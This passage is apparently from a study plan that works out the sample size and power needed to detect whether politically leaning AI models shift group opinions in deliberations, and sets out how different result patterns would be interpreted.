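**Sample size.** The default summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment moved opinion by 0.1 on a scale four points wide, or 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. If individual changes typically vary by 15 points and have a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the average change would vary by about nine points from group to group. An 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference between two conditions would then require about 205 groups in each, or roughly 3,100 people across all three conditions. With 46 groups per condition,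 as Córdova and colleagues had, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about five points or more.

If only the left-leaning model's groups ended up to the left of the groups given fixed messages, that would be good evidence that a model's leaning carries over. If both models' groups ended up to the left by the same amount, the models' policy answers would be a poor guide to their effect on discussions, and the cause would have to be something the models share. In that case, using proposals from a recent deliberative poll would help show whether people had moved further left than they do after a balanced discussion.
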